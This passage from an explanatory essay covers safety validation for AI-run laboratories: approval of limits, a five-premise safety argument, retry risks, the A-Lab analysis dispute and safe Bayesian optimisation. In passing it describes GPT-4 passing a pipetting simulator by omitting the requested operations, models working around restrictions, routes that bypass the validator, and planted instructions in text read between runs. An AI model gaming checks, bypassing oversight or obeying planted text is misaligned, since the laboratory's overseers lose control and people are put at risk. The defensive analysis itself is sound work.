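The comparison is a little unfair to the agent because it also had to find the best amount of every oxidant and rank all six. It produced the full ranking in every replay with 12 or more injections. But on a tidy plate like this one, a few lines of code can choose wells about as quickly. The agent's main advantage is therefore probably in interpreting the data.

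The limit also affected the agent's strategy. In the one replay with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at injection 21. A generous limit may therefore slow the search for the best result, although a single replay is weak evidence.

The best condition is also uncertain. With the best well set to 100, the four amounts of permanganate gave 30, 78, 27 and 100. The dip at the third amount is much larger than the estimated measurement error of 13%. It may be real chemistry, or something may have gone wrong when people prepared that well. Each condition had only one reaction, and measuring the same well again wouldn't show which explanation is right.

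### The limit that changed

The researcher approved a limit of 20 injections, but about 20 minutes later decided to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record without going through the approval step. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design.

The agent didn't cause the change, and the person who wanted it had the authority to approve it. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, which was within the original limit. The higher limit would have mattered only afterwards, when the researcher asked to rerun the two failed wells. The instrument computer rejected the agent's request for the first rerun because someone was operating the instrument directly.

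Still, the software compares each request with the campaign record, and it accepted a number that had never appeared on an approval card. It would presumably have accepted 300 as well, so anyone who can write to the record can change what the agent may do, on purpose or by mistake. The software could prevent this by treating every amendment as a new version of the limits that needs its own approval, and refusing to run if the current version hasn't been approved. Changing the limits also affects what earlier checks can guarantee about the whole campaign.

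### Who has authority over the limits

In both campaigns, people held the final authority, but they exercised it in different ways.

| What can change | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | The agent in Toronto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | GPT-5 chose reagents and volumes | The agent chose the order of wells and which to repeat |
| The protocol | Ginkgo's staff wrote and improved it | The researcher approved one measurement method |
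| The permitted materials | GPT-5 suggested reagents, and staff bought and added them | Only the registered wells, which people had prepared |
| The model's tools | People added several before round 3 | No change reported |
| The objective | People chose it | The agent drafted it and the researcher approved it |
| The campaign limits | Ginkgo's staff set them and revised the schema | The researcher approved them and later raised one |

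At Ginkgo, the limits were mostly in the schema and the stock list, which staff could edit. Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty told R&D World that people had also chosen the scientific direction and the objective. This arrangement let the team improve the campaign quickly by closing gaps GPT-5 found in the schema and adding useful reagents it requested to the stock list. But each change altered what GPT-5 was allowed to do, and later readers have to reconstruct each round's rules from the description of the campaign.

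The Toronto design makes the limits easier to find because a researcher approves them in one place before the campaign starts. The software then tests every request against them. The design's weakness was that it was designed for limits that would not change. Both teams changed their rules partway through, for sensible reasons, so a laboratory should expect to do the same and set up a proper procedure for making such changes.

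The models also influenced their limits, though they had no authority over them. GPT-5's suggestions determined many of the reagents it later received, and the Toronto agent wrote the first draft of its own limits. The protection from these limits then depends on how carefully a person reads the model's proposals. A card with one method, 28 wells and a maximum number of injections takes a minute to check, but a ranked list of more than 20 reagents takes much longer, especially if the reviewer has to consider how each new one might react with everything already on the shelf.

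## What validation guarantees for one run

An accepted protocol has passed a check, but whether its run is actually safe depends on more than the check. The argument that it is safe has five premises:

1. The specification excludes the harms that matter.
2. The validator is sound: it never accepts a protocol that breaks the specification, as judged in its own model of the laboratory.
3. That model covers what really happens.
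4. The compiler and the devices preserve the protocol's meaning.
5. No other route leads to the equipment.

If all five are true, every accepted run is free of those harms, whoever proposed it.

The conclusion follows because most of the premises place one set of possible events inside another. As before, $D(C(p), s)$ is everything the devices might do with the compiled commands, $\alpha$ translates this back into the protocol's terms, and $B(p, s)$ is everything the protocol permits from the true laboratory state $s$. Let $M(p, \hat{s})$ be everything the validator's model predicts could happen from the recorded state $\hat{s}$, and let $S$ be everything the specification allows. For an accepted protocol,

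$$\alpha\big(D(C(p), s)\big) \subseteq B(p, s) \subseteq M(p, \hat{s}) \subseteq S.$$

These inclusions are premises 4, 3 and 2, from left to right. Premise 1 is that $S$ contains none of the harms that matter, and premise 5 is that nothing else sets the machines in motion. For example, if the specification limits each well to 200 µL, no well in an accepted run ever holds more.

### Why nobody has to trust the proposer

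Nothing in this chain depends on who or what proposed the protocol, so the guarantee is the same whether the protocol came from a language model, an experienced chemist or a program that combines steps at random. This is the main attraction of validation. A laboratory doesn't have to show that its model is honest or competent, or understand how it works, and it can switch to a new model without redoing the argument.

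Getting the same assurance by examining the model would be much harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal verification tools can usefully handle. A validator only has to check the protocol, which for the serial dilution compiles to about 1,000 steps.

Asking the model to judge its own work isn't a good substitute. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Research Agents* that when GPT-4 evaluated its own results in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, it could not reliably distinguish correct outcomes from flawed ones. Newer models may judge better, but the five-premise argument doesn't depend on that.

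The guarantee is fully independent of the proposer only if its premises hold for every protocol. If the validator's model of the laboratory is wrong about one protocol in 10,000, a proposer that chooses at random will seldom hit the error. But searching the simulator for outstanding results may find it quickly, because an error in the simulator can look like one.

### World model, specification and verifier

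Laboratory validation is a special case of a broader proposal for AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems have quantitative guarantees built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows, ideally with a proof, that the system or its output satisfies the specification in the world model.

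They rank versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Premise | A weak version | A strong version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 1 | Level 2 of 7: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Level 6: handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| Verifier | 2 | Level 1 of 10: improvised tests | Level 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
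| World model | 3 | Level 1 of 5: a trained black-box simulator | Level 4: a model proven to be a sound simplification of physical laws |

In AEGIS, a language model applies rules written in English. These rules fit Level 2 for specifications. A handwritten limit on well volume fits Level 3, which covers limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues consider verifiers strong enough only at Levels 8 to 10.

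Their scheme also includes Premise 5, since the verifier must approve any output before it can affect the world. They note that the guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret the AI system.

Their examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. A laboratory is one of the easier cases because people built it and chose its materials, and each run ends after a limited time.

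### Harms that nobody wrote down

The obvious weakness of premise 1 is that people can only exclude harms they have thought of. They also have to express each harm as something software can calculate, and a protocol can meet the calculated limit and still cause the harm. A limit of 80 °C may work well as a stand-in for "no violent reactions" while chemists write the protocols. But a planner that optimizes for reaction speed may choose a much stronger oxidant at 79 °C. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

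One answer is to list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. Suppose a laboratory stocks 20 liquids. They form 190 pairs, which a chemist can realistically review, and 1,140 sets of three. The specification can allow the approved pairs and forbid every mixture of three or more until someone has reviewed it. A dangerous mixture of three liquids then fails the check even if nobody foresaw it.

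A permitted list leads to more wrong refusals and still protects only against the kinds of harm it describes. For example, approving a pair of liquids doesn't limit how much of them the robot may mix, or at what temperature.

### What different checks offer

Premise 2 concerns the validator, which is a program and may have bugs. A proof about its design doesn't rule out a typo in its code. This is a serious problem for a large validator, but the part that people must trust can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check one.

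In a laboratory, the proposer could submit a short argument along with its protocol. Suppose the protocol starts with 20 mL in a 30 mL flask and adds 0.1 mL at a time until the pH reaches 7, at most 50 times. The proposer states that after $k$ additions the flask holds $20 + 0.1k$ mL. The validator only has to confirm that this is true at the start, that it stays true after each addition, and that the loop stops at $k = 50$. The flask then never holds more than 25 mL, regardless of the pH readings. If the proposer's statement is false, the check fails, so the laboratory doesn't have to trust the proposer here either.

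Few laboratory checks come with a proof. BioScript provides one, but it holds relative to a model, the system's hazard table. AEGIS provides only a measured detection rate, which may not hold for other experiments or for a new proposer that makes different mistakes.

A simple limit provides a different guarantee, that a setting will stay within a given range. If the software rejects any heater setting above 80 °C, the heater will never receive a setting of 90 °C, and establishing this requires neither a detection rate nor a model of the chemistry. But the limit applies only to the setting. A reaction that produces its own heat can still take the flask above 80 °C, and 60 °C is already too hot for some mixtures.

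### Twelve attempts

A measured error rate becomes less reassuring if the proposer can try again. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad plans, and the proposer may submit 12 independent variants of a bad plan. The checker rejects all 12 with probability $0.98^{12} \approx 0.78$, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 0.22,$$

or about 22%. Twelve is a realistic number, since LabCompiler allows 12 rounds for a repair. Storing the first verdict on each file doesn't help here because every variant is a new file.

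Retries also make an accepted plan more likely to be bad. Suppose one request in ten has no safe version, and the checker accepts every good plan. About 0.2% of accepted plans are bad with one attempt per request, and about 2.3% with 12 attempts. To bring a bad request's chance of getting through back down to the single-attempt level of 2%, the checker would have to wrongly accept no more than 0.17% of bad plans.

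A sound, deterministic checker removes this problem for every fault its model can represent. It never accepts a plan with such a fault, so the chance of a wrong acceptance is $1 - (1 - 0)^{12} = 0$ after 12 attempts and still 0 after 12,000. Retries are then harmless, and the error messages help the proposer reach a valid plan. Determinism alone isn't enough, because a deterministic checker with a gap gives the same file the same verdict every time but may still accept a faulty variant of that file.

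Even with a sound checker, retries aren't entirely safe, because of premise 3. The checker rejects every plan with a fault that the model represents, so any bad plan accepted after retries has a fault that the model leaves out.

The 22% also assumes that the attempts are independent, and the real figure could be lower or higher:

- If all 12 variants share one fault, the checker may notice it every time or never. In the extreme case, the chance of acceptance stays at 2%.
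- If the proposer learns from each rejection, the chance can be well above 22%. GPT-4's pipetting script, which avoided the simulator's errors by leaving out the requested operations, shows how this can happen.

The benefit of adding a second checker also depends on whether errors are independent. Two checkers that each miss 2% of bad plans would together miss 0.04% if their errors were independent, and 12 attempts would then get a bad plan past both about 0.5% of the time. If both rely on the same incorrect bottle label, the second would not catch the resulting error. A laboratory can also limit the number of attempts and have a person review any request that keeps failing.

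### Whether anyone can model a laboratory

Critics of formal verification have concentrated on premise 3. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to turn into symbols. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers used a formal tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. In one analysis of Mars missions, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

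Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person could require simulating the whole body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Dickson adds that even a perfect model would need detailed data about starting conditions, which is often the most expensive part to obtain.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection, that the scheme mostly moves the problem. Someone who proves that a system is safe in a world model still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into listing the threats and examining each one directly.

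Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated some of this and gave three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is only as strong as the model deserves.
- Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.
- An AI system can only carry out dangerous, complicated plans if the world is predictable enough to plan in, and then an accurate world model should be possible too.

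The point about explicit beliefs applies well to a laboratory. A chemist who approves a protocol by reading it also relies on a model of what will happen, but nobody else can inspect that model. The argument about complicated plans is much weaker here, because a flask can explode without anybody planning it, even in a laboratory that nobody can predict.

One commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is much easier than proving that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the scheme, replied that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to verify, so they don't have to verify every possible system. Another commenter answered that some properties still can't be proven. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions,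 but proving that it causes no other harm would require a list of everything it might harm.

Some laboratory hazards are easy to model and others are not. Checking that a well stays below 200 µL takes only addition and subtraction. Predicting whether a new compound is poisonous may be impossible, but the laboratory can treat every new compound as poisonous, make only 20 µL of it and keep it in a sealed cabinet. The specification then has to require that the cabinet stay closed, which software can check. A commenter in the same discussion observed that engineers routinely do something similar, overbuilding systems to suppress effects they can't model well.

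A validator can also check a protocol against the worst case. Its world model can consider a range of outcomes instead of predicting one, as long as the range always includes the real outcome. Suppose each transfer may be off by 5% in either direction. The tutorial's dilution fills some wells to their capacity of 200 µL, so they could receive 210 µL, and the validator rejects the protocol. With 95 µL each of water and dye, a well could receive at most 199.5 µL, and the protocol passes.

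Validation only works for effects that someone has thought of, and VERID's simulator left out the layering of the dye. If the simulator had allowed each transfer to carry between 50% and 70% of the dye, it could not have confirmed a two-fold dilution, and the problem would have come up before the run.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for the remaining doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

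$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

For the 1,000 steps of the serial dilution and $\epsilon$ = 1 in 10,000, this gives about 90%. A run of 100 steps gives 99%, which is another reason to prefer short runs. The true probability of a safe run is usually higher, since most wrong predictions do no harm. But someone has to estimate $\epsilon$, and experience with dyed water is of little use in estimating it for a new chemical reaction.

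Models that learn could make premise 3 easier to satisfy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, proposes that agents refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler symbolic version for software to verify. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the simplified version's error. A laboratory could use these measurements to set its safety margins, although the combined approach is still mostly a research plan.

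AI's progress in mathematics helps less with this premise. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro reported that experts expected AI to match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that. This makes premise 2 easier to satisfy. But as Dickson argued, the hardest work comes earlier, in writing the model and the specification.

### Whether the proof describes this machine

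Dickson asks how anyone can know, even with a correct proof and a good model, that the physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and one remedy they describe is to build equipment from simple parts, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering.

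Laboratories can catch everyday faults more easily by testing the whole chain on something harmless. If a protocol tells the robot to dispense 100 µL of water onto a balance, the reading should rise by 0.1 g. A wrong unit in the compiler, a faulty driver or a worn pump would change that number. A wrong reading doesn't identify the cause, but it shows that premise 4 is false for this command on this day.

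Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical system needs continuous inspection. This is a reasonable requirement for a laboratory that already calibrates its instruments. Customers of a cloud laboratory will find it harder to meet, because they can't inspect the instruments themselves and have to rely on the operator's records.

### Other routes to the equipment

Premise 5 fails if the proposer can reach the machines without going through the validator. The robot's computer may accept remote logins, or an old script may still have a working password. The proposer could also change what the validator relies on. An agent that can change a reservoir's recorded volume from 3 mL to 12 mL can get a protocol accepted without accessing the robot.

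Models have sometimes worked around restrictions, as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, so an instruction not to use another route is not enough. Relying on one would also require trusting the proposer, and the main advantage of the argument is that it does not need that trust.

The laboratory has to close the other routes with measures that work whatever the model does. It can put the instruments on a separate network, give their passwords only to the software that runs accepted protocols, and store the specification and the laboratory state where the proposer can read but not change them. It can also compare each instrument's log with the list of accepted protocols to find commands that came by another route.

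Manual steps are harder to cover, because a model can ask a technician directly to move a plate or add a reagent, and the technician may do it. The laboratory can require such requests to go through the validator too, as protocol steps that a person carries out.

### What Safe-SDL proves, assumes and measures

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, tries to combine all of this for laboratories. It claims mathematically grounded safety guarantees and practical validation. The table compares its design with the five premises.

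| Premise | Safe-SDL's design | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Specification | People write limits on temperatures, pressures, mixtures and positions | Assumed to cover the important hazards |
| 2. Sound validator | A small "safety kernel" makes every safety decision | Recommends formal verification, but verifies no kernel |
| 3. Model | A digital twin simulates the whole run | Assumed to be accurate enough |
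| 4. Compiler and devices | Dedicated hardware with verified firmware applies the final limits | Assumed |
| 5. No other route | The hardware accepts commands only from the layer with the kernel | Assumed |

The proven part is a standard result about control barrier functions, which *Safe-SDL* takes from earlier work. The flask with a limit of 65 °C shows how it works. Let $h = 65 - T$ be the remaining margin. The rule $dT/dt \le 0.2\,(65 - T)$ means that $dh/dt \ge -0.2h$, so after $t$ minutes

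$$h(t) \ge h(0)\, e^{-0.2t}.$$

A flask that starts at 60 °C still has a margin of at least 0.7 °C after 10 minutes, and although the margin can keep shrinking indefinitely, it never reaches zero.

This result assumes that the equations for the flask are correct, that the sensor is accurate, and that the controller can always find a command that satisfies the rule. When there are several limits, a single command must satisfy all of them, and such a command may not exist even if the controller could satisfy each limit separately. For example, if the only way to cool a flask quickly is to add cold solvent, and the flask is already full, the controller must break either the temperature limit or the volume limit.

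*Safe-SDL* also argues that a single failure must get through several independent layers of protection before it can cause physical harm. But the layers share information. If a bottle of bleach has the wrong label, the twin simulates the wrong liquid, the kernel tests the wrong mixture, and nothing triggers the temperature controller.

The researchers report no measurements of their own. They cite LabSafety Bench, a set of questions about laboratory hazards, as evidence that language models often fail to recognise danger. That evidence supports having a validator but doesn't test the one they propose.

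*Safe-SDL* describes a case in which a model proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicted a spike to 300 °C, the kernel blocked the plan, and the model changed it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a documented intervention in connection with UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories.

*UniLabOS* (2025) describes four case studies, none of which includes this event. The closest is an electrolysis experiment in which the system reacted to contaminated water by switching modes and reducing the current from 1.5 to about 0.7 amperes to protect the catalyst. It was responding to live feedback, not to a check that had refused a model's plan. The two systems also use the abbreviation CRUTD differently. In *UniLabOS* it stands for operations on laboratory records, such as "update" and "transfer", while in *Safe-SDL* it stands for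 the steps from request to execution.

*Safe-SDL* leaves deployment results to future versions but proposes useful metrics, including the incident rate and the share of safe operations that the system wrongly blocks. Under its proposal, a laboratory would gain autonomy after a record without incidents, typically over hundreds of operations. Even 300 operations without an incident would not rule out an incident rate of 1%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of such a record ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). At 20 operations a day, that system would average an incident every five days.

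### Safe runs that teach nothing

A protocol that does nothing satisfies all the usual safety rules. The five-premise argument establishes only that a run is free of the harms in the specification, and those harms usually don't include pointless experiments, such as the reversed serial dilution.

Xu and colleagues distinguish several ways for an automated experiment to fail. The machines may not carry out the intended experiment. The experiment may be a poor choice for the question, so that its result changes nobody's mind. Or the data may not support the claim drawn from them. A validator mainly addresses the first failure, and only in part. It can also address a little of the second if the scientist writes the expected outcome into the specification.

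*Safe-SDL* describes an automated chemistry system that made the intended product along with an unexpected by-product. The two had the same mass, so the mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, and the system recorded a successful synthesis. This put no one in immediate danger, but when the system used the material in later steps, it produced a complex mixture instead of the target compound.

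## From safe runs to a safe campaign

The unnoticed by-product spoiled later steps, even though those steps may have gone exactly to plan. A series of safe runs isn't automatically a safe campaign, because later runs use materials and data from earlier ones, and people may change the rules between runs.

### When safety carries over

Let $G$ be the set of permitted laboratory states, such as those in which no bottle is overfull and no reactor is heating up by itself. A whole campaign is safe if four conditions hold:

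1. The campaign starts in a permitted state, so $s_1 \in G$.
2. Every accepted run that starts in a permitted state obeys the specification throughout and ends in a permitted state, even if a monitor stops it early.
3. The laboratory stays in a permitted state between runs.
4. Nobody weakens the specification or the campaign limits along the way.

Run 1 then starts and ends in $G$, so run 2 starts in $G$, and so on. In symbols,

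$$s_1 \in G \quad\text{and}\quad \big(s_t \in G \Rightarrow s_{t+1} \in G\big) \quad\text{give}\quad s_t \in G \text{ for every } t.$$

This is mathematical induction, and it works for any number of runs.

The five premises for a single run don't cover the state in which the run must end. Suppose a protocol keeps a reactor below its limit of 80 °C throughout the run, and then ends by switching off the cooling. The reactor then overheats while the model is reading the data. The specification must therefore require a final state in which the laboratory can safely wait.

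### The fourth run overflows

Suppose a robot empties its liquid waste into a 1-litre bottle. Each run adds 300 mL, and the validator checks that the waste fits into an empty bottle.

| Run | Already in the bottle | Check that assumes an empty bottle | Check that keeps a running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 mL | 300 mL: accept | 300 mL: accept |
| 2 | 300 mL | 300 mL: accept | 600 mL: accept |
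| 3 | 600 mL | 300 mL: accept | 900 mL: accept |
| 4 | 900 mL | 300 mL: accept | 1,200 mL: reject |

With the first check, the fourth run spills 200 mL. The check is correct if every run starts with an empty bottle, but the bottle is no longer empty after run 1.

To repair the induction, either the laboratory can empty the waste bottle after every run, or the validator can carry the total forward from one run to the next. A persistent twin like VERID's could store this total if its model included the bottle.

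A running total is only right if the software records everything that enters or leaves the bottle. If a student pours in 150 mL by hand, the third run overflows the bottle while the record shows 900 mL. A scale under the bottle would reveal the difference. The record also needs to include what the waste contains, because waste from two runs can be harmless separately but react when mixed.

### A small risk, 480 times

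Suppose one accepted run in 1,000 does serious harm because of something the checks missed. Over 480 independent runs, the number of plates in GPT-5's protein campaign, the chance of at least one such run is

$$1 - 0.999^{480} \approx 0.38.$$

If the runs aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 0.1% to 48%. It is low when all the misses have the same cause, because most campaigns then have no misses and a few have many.

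To reduce the risk for the whole campaign to 1%, the laboratory would have to limit harmful misses to about one run in 48,000. To establish that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, it would need about 144,000 runs without harm, or 300 campaigns of this size.

Sound checks help because they remove whole classes of fault from the calculation. The laboratory can also work with small volumes so that any faults the checks miss do less harm. A 38% chance of a fault is acceptable if the worst outcome is some spilled food dye, but not if it is an explosion.

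### Harms that no single run contains

Some harms arise only from the total across runs. If each run exposes a technician to 15% of the permitted daily dose of a vapour, six runs in a day are acceptable and a seventh is not. If each run leaves 20 mL of a flammable by-product on a shelf that may hold 500 mL, the 26th run breaks the limit. A validator can handle both limits like the limit on measurements, by adding each new request to a stored total. The exposure total resets every day, but the stock total falls only when someone disposes of the by-product.

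Other harms depend on the order and combination of runs. One run might make a harmless compound, a second might modify it, and a third might turn the result into something dangerous. Checking each run's products separately finds no danger until the third run, and may miss it even then if that run's protocol lists its starting material only as "product of run 14".

The validator then needs the campaign's history as well as the current state. In the earlier notation, $V(p_t, s_t)$ becomes $V(p_t, s_t, H_{t-1})$, and software has to trace every sample back to its origins. People also have to specify which end results are forbidden, which is difficult for a substance nobody has made. The history covers only one laboratory, so if a customer divides the work between several, each laboratory will have only part of the history.

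### Why biosecurity needs its own controls

Equipment safety covers what happens in the laboratory during a run, while biosecurity covers whether someone could use the organisms, materials or data to harm people elsewhere. A robot moves 100 µL of a dangerous culture in the same way as 100 µL of a harmless one, so a check on volumes, temperatures and collisions gives the same result for both.

Equipment checks and biosecurity checks also have to respond differently. Equipment checks mostly deal with mistakes, and a detailed error message helps the proposer correct them. But if someone is trying to get around a biosecurity check, that much detail would show them what to disguise. A biosecurity check should therefore give little detail, limit retries and refer doubtful requests to a person.

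That person should be independent of the campaign. A chemist may have good reasons to override a false alarm about two solvents, but shouldn't be able to approve their own exception to a biosecurity rule. Stopping the machines is also much less useful here, because it doesn't recover samples or data that have already left the building.

### Finding things that aren't there

Suppose a model tests 100 additives, none of which has any effect, and counts a result as a discovery if chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. On average it makes five false discoveries, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05%.

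The search for the best recipe has a similar problem. Suppose 100 recipes are equally good, and measurements of identical mixtures vary by 17%, as they did at Ginkgo after its staff had improved the process. The highest of 100 single measurements will be about 43% above the true value on average. With four copies of each recipe, the highest average will still be about 21% too high. Testing the winner again removes this bias if the laboratory reports only the new measurement.

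The correction requires knowing how many comparisons the model made, including those it abandoned. One reason Ding and colleagues give for distrusting automated research is that results can be chosen afterwards from many attempts. Of the 24 systems they examined, mostly for computational research, only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A laboratory that stores every proposal and result can at least count the attempts.

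### Valid runs with misleading data

A fault that changes the data without stopping the run can go unnoticed and misdirect later runs. Suppose a plate reader loses 1% of its sensitivity with every run while the model gradually increases the potassium in its recipes. After 20 runs, an unchanged sample reads 18% lower, so potassium appears harmful. The model may then spend the rest of the campaign on recipes with too little potassium.

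Xu and colleagues point out that a signal can vary because of the specimen, drift in the apparatus or an artefact of the measurement. If the model receives only a score, it can't distinguish a poor experiment from a good one that the machines carried out badly. Missing data can also be misleading. If the most productive mixtures are also the thickest and tend to block the pipette, most of the model's data will come from less productive ones.

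The usual remedy is to repeat a control, a sample whose result should stay the same. If the same mixture is on all 20 plates and its reading falls by 18%, the drift is obvious and the model can correct for it. This assumes the fault affects the control and the other samples equally, so the control won't reveal a blocked pipette channel that serves only other wells.

Controls help even less if the instrument works but the software misinterprets its readings in the same way every time. A dispute about the A-Lab centred on this problem.

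### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) describes 17 days in which the A-Lab carried out 353 experiments. According to Chemistry World (2024), the paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts, a success rate of 71%. The first recipes came from models that were trained on published syntheses and were much narrower than a general language model. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software identified the compounds from the pattern.

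These identifications determined what the laboratory did next. If the software found that the target made up more than half of the product, the laboratory stopped working on that target. Otherwise, an algorithm proposed another recipe. The algorithm also kept a database of 88 reactions between pairs of substances and used it to skip recipes whose results it could infer, which could reduce the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%. A wrong identification could therefore end a search too early or prevent the laboratory from testing a recipe that would have worked.

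Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised "very serious problems" with the analysis. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data, which he argued confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues published the full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, in March 2024. They examined the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes and found errors in the analysis of 35. They concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly in 18 cases, and there was no evidence for the predicted arrangement of the atoms in 24.

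The second problem arises because the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In many real compounds, two elements share the same positions at random, and chemists already knew such disordered versions of most of the targets. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have produced an extra peak if its magnesium and nickel atoms were ordered, but the peak was missing. The spacing of the atoms also matched an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The spacings of the pure oxides are 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms, so a three-to-one mixture should have

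$$0.75 \times 4.214 + 0.25 \times 4.172 \approx 4.204,$$

and the A-Lab's file gave 4.203. (People had reground and reheated this particular sample, but the problem of identifying it was the same.) Five other targets were probably known relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

In January 2026 the journal published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After analysing the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive, so the paper now reports 36 successes from 57 targets. The critics examined a different set of 36, which included two samples finished by hand and left out seven partial successes.

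The critics were largely right about novelty, as there is no good evidence that the A-Lab discovered new compositions. It probably made most of the compositions it was aiming for, but whether it made its targets depends partly on the definition, because the corrected paper also counts a partly disordered version as a success. The new analysis, which independent reviewers assessed, addresses the poor fits. But Leeman and colleagues argue that even a good fit doesn't prove a structure, and that researchers should first try to explain the pattern with known materials.

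The corrected paper maintains that the software generally identifies the main component reliably, and that this component guides later recipes. If so, the errors did less damage to the campaign than to its conclusions. But mistakes could now spread faster. Sisson reports that the A-Lab has a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments, working about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Measuring a sample again doesn't help if the same software analyzes the second pattern. The laboratory needs a different kind of measurement, or at least an analysis that checks for known materials before checking for the target.

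### Text that arrives between runs

Between runs, the model may also read papers, suppliers' web pages or messages, as GPT-5 could after it got internet access. These texts can contain mistakes, or instructions that someone planted to influence the model.

Such a text can change the next proposal but not a run already under way, because the accepted protocol can't change. If at 14:10 the model reads a page that recommends doubling the dose, a run that started at 14:00 continues with the original dose. This assumes that the model has no other way to affect the run, such as editing a file that the protocol reads during the run.

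The next protocol still has to pass the validator, so a planted instruction can't cause a well to be overfilled if the validator's checks are sound. But it can still make the model waste the remaining measurements or pursue a different objective. If the model copies the instruction into its notes, the instruction may influence every later run. The laboratory can store each proposal with what the model read before making it, so people can find the source of a strange decision.

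### When people change the limits

Requiring a person to approve every changed limit protects the induction's fourth condition. The Toronto campaign's software didn't enforce that condition when a researcher raised a limit outside the approval step. But a person can still approve too large a change in small steps. Suppose each request raises a temperature limit by 5 °C because the previous runs went well. Each request looks reasonable, but after 12 approvals a limit of 60 °C has become 120 °C, which the person might have refused at the start. A request should therefore show the original limit and the total change as well as the latest step.

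Tightening a limit also requires care. If the waste bottle already holds 900 mL and someone lowers its limit to 800 mL, the laboratory is immediately outside its permitted states, and somebody has to empty the bottle before the next run.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

So far, people have set the limits before the campaign. Sometimes nobody knows the safe limit, and the laboratory has to find it without crossing it.

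Bayesian optimisation chooses each experiment using a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the result for every possible setting and the uncertainty of each prediction. In *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of handling limits. Constrained optimisation requires only the final answer to stay within the limits, while safe optimisation requires every experiment to do so with high probability. A laboratory that needs safe runs should therefore check which kind its software uses.

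The best-known safe method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced. It starts from at least one setting that people know to be safe. Let $f(x)$ be the true result at setting $x$, which must stay above a threshold $h$, and let $\ell_t(x)$ be the lowest value that the statistical model considers plausible. SafeOpt accepts a new setting $x'$ if some setting $x$ that is already in the safe set satisfies

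$$\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the settings and $L$ is the fastest rate at which $f$ can change. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the safe set, it tries the one with the most uncertain result.

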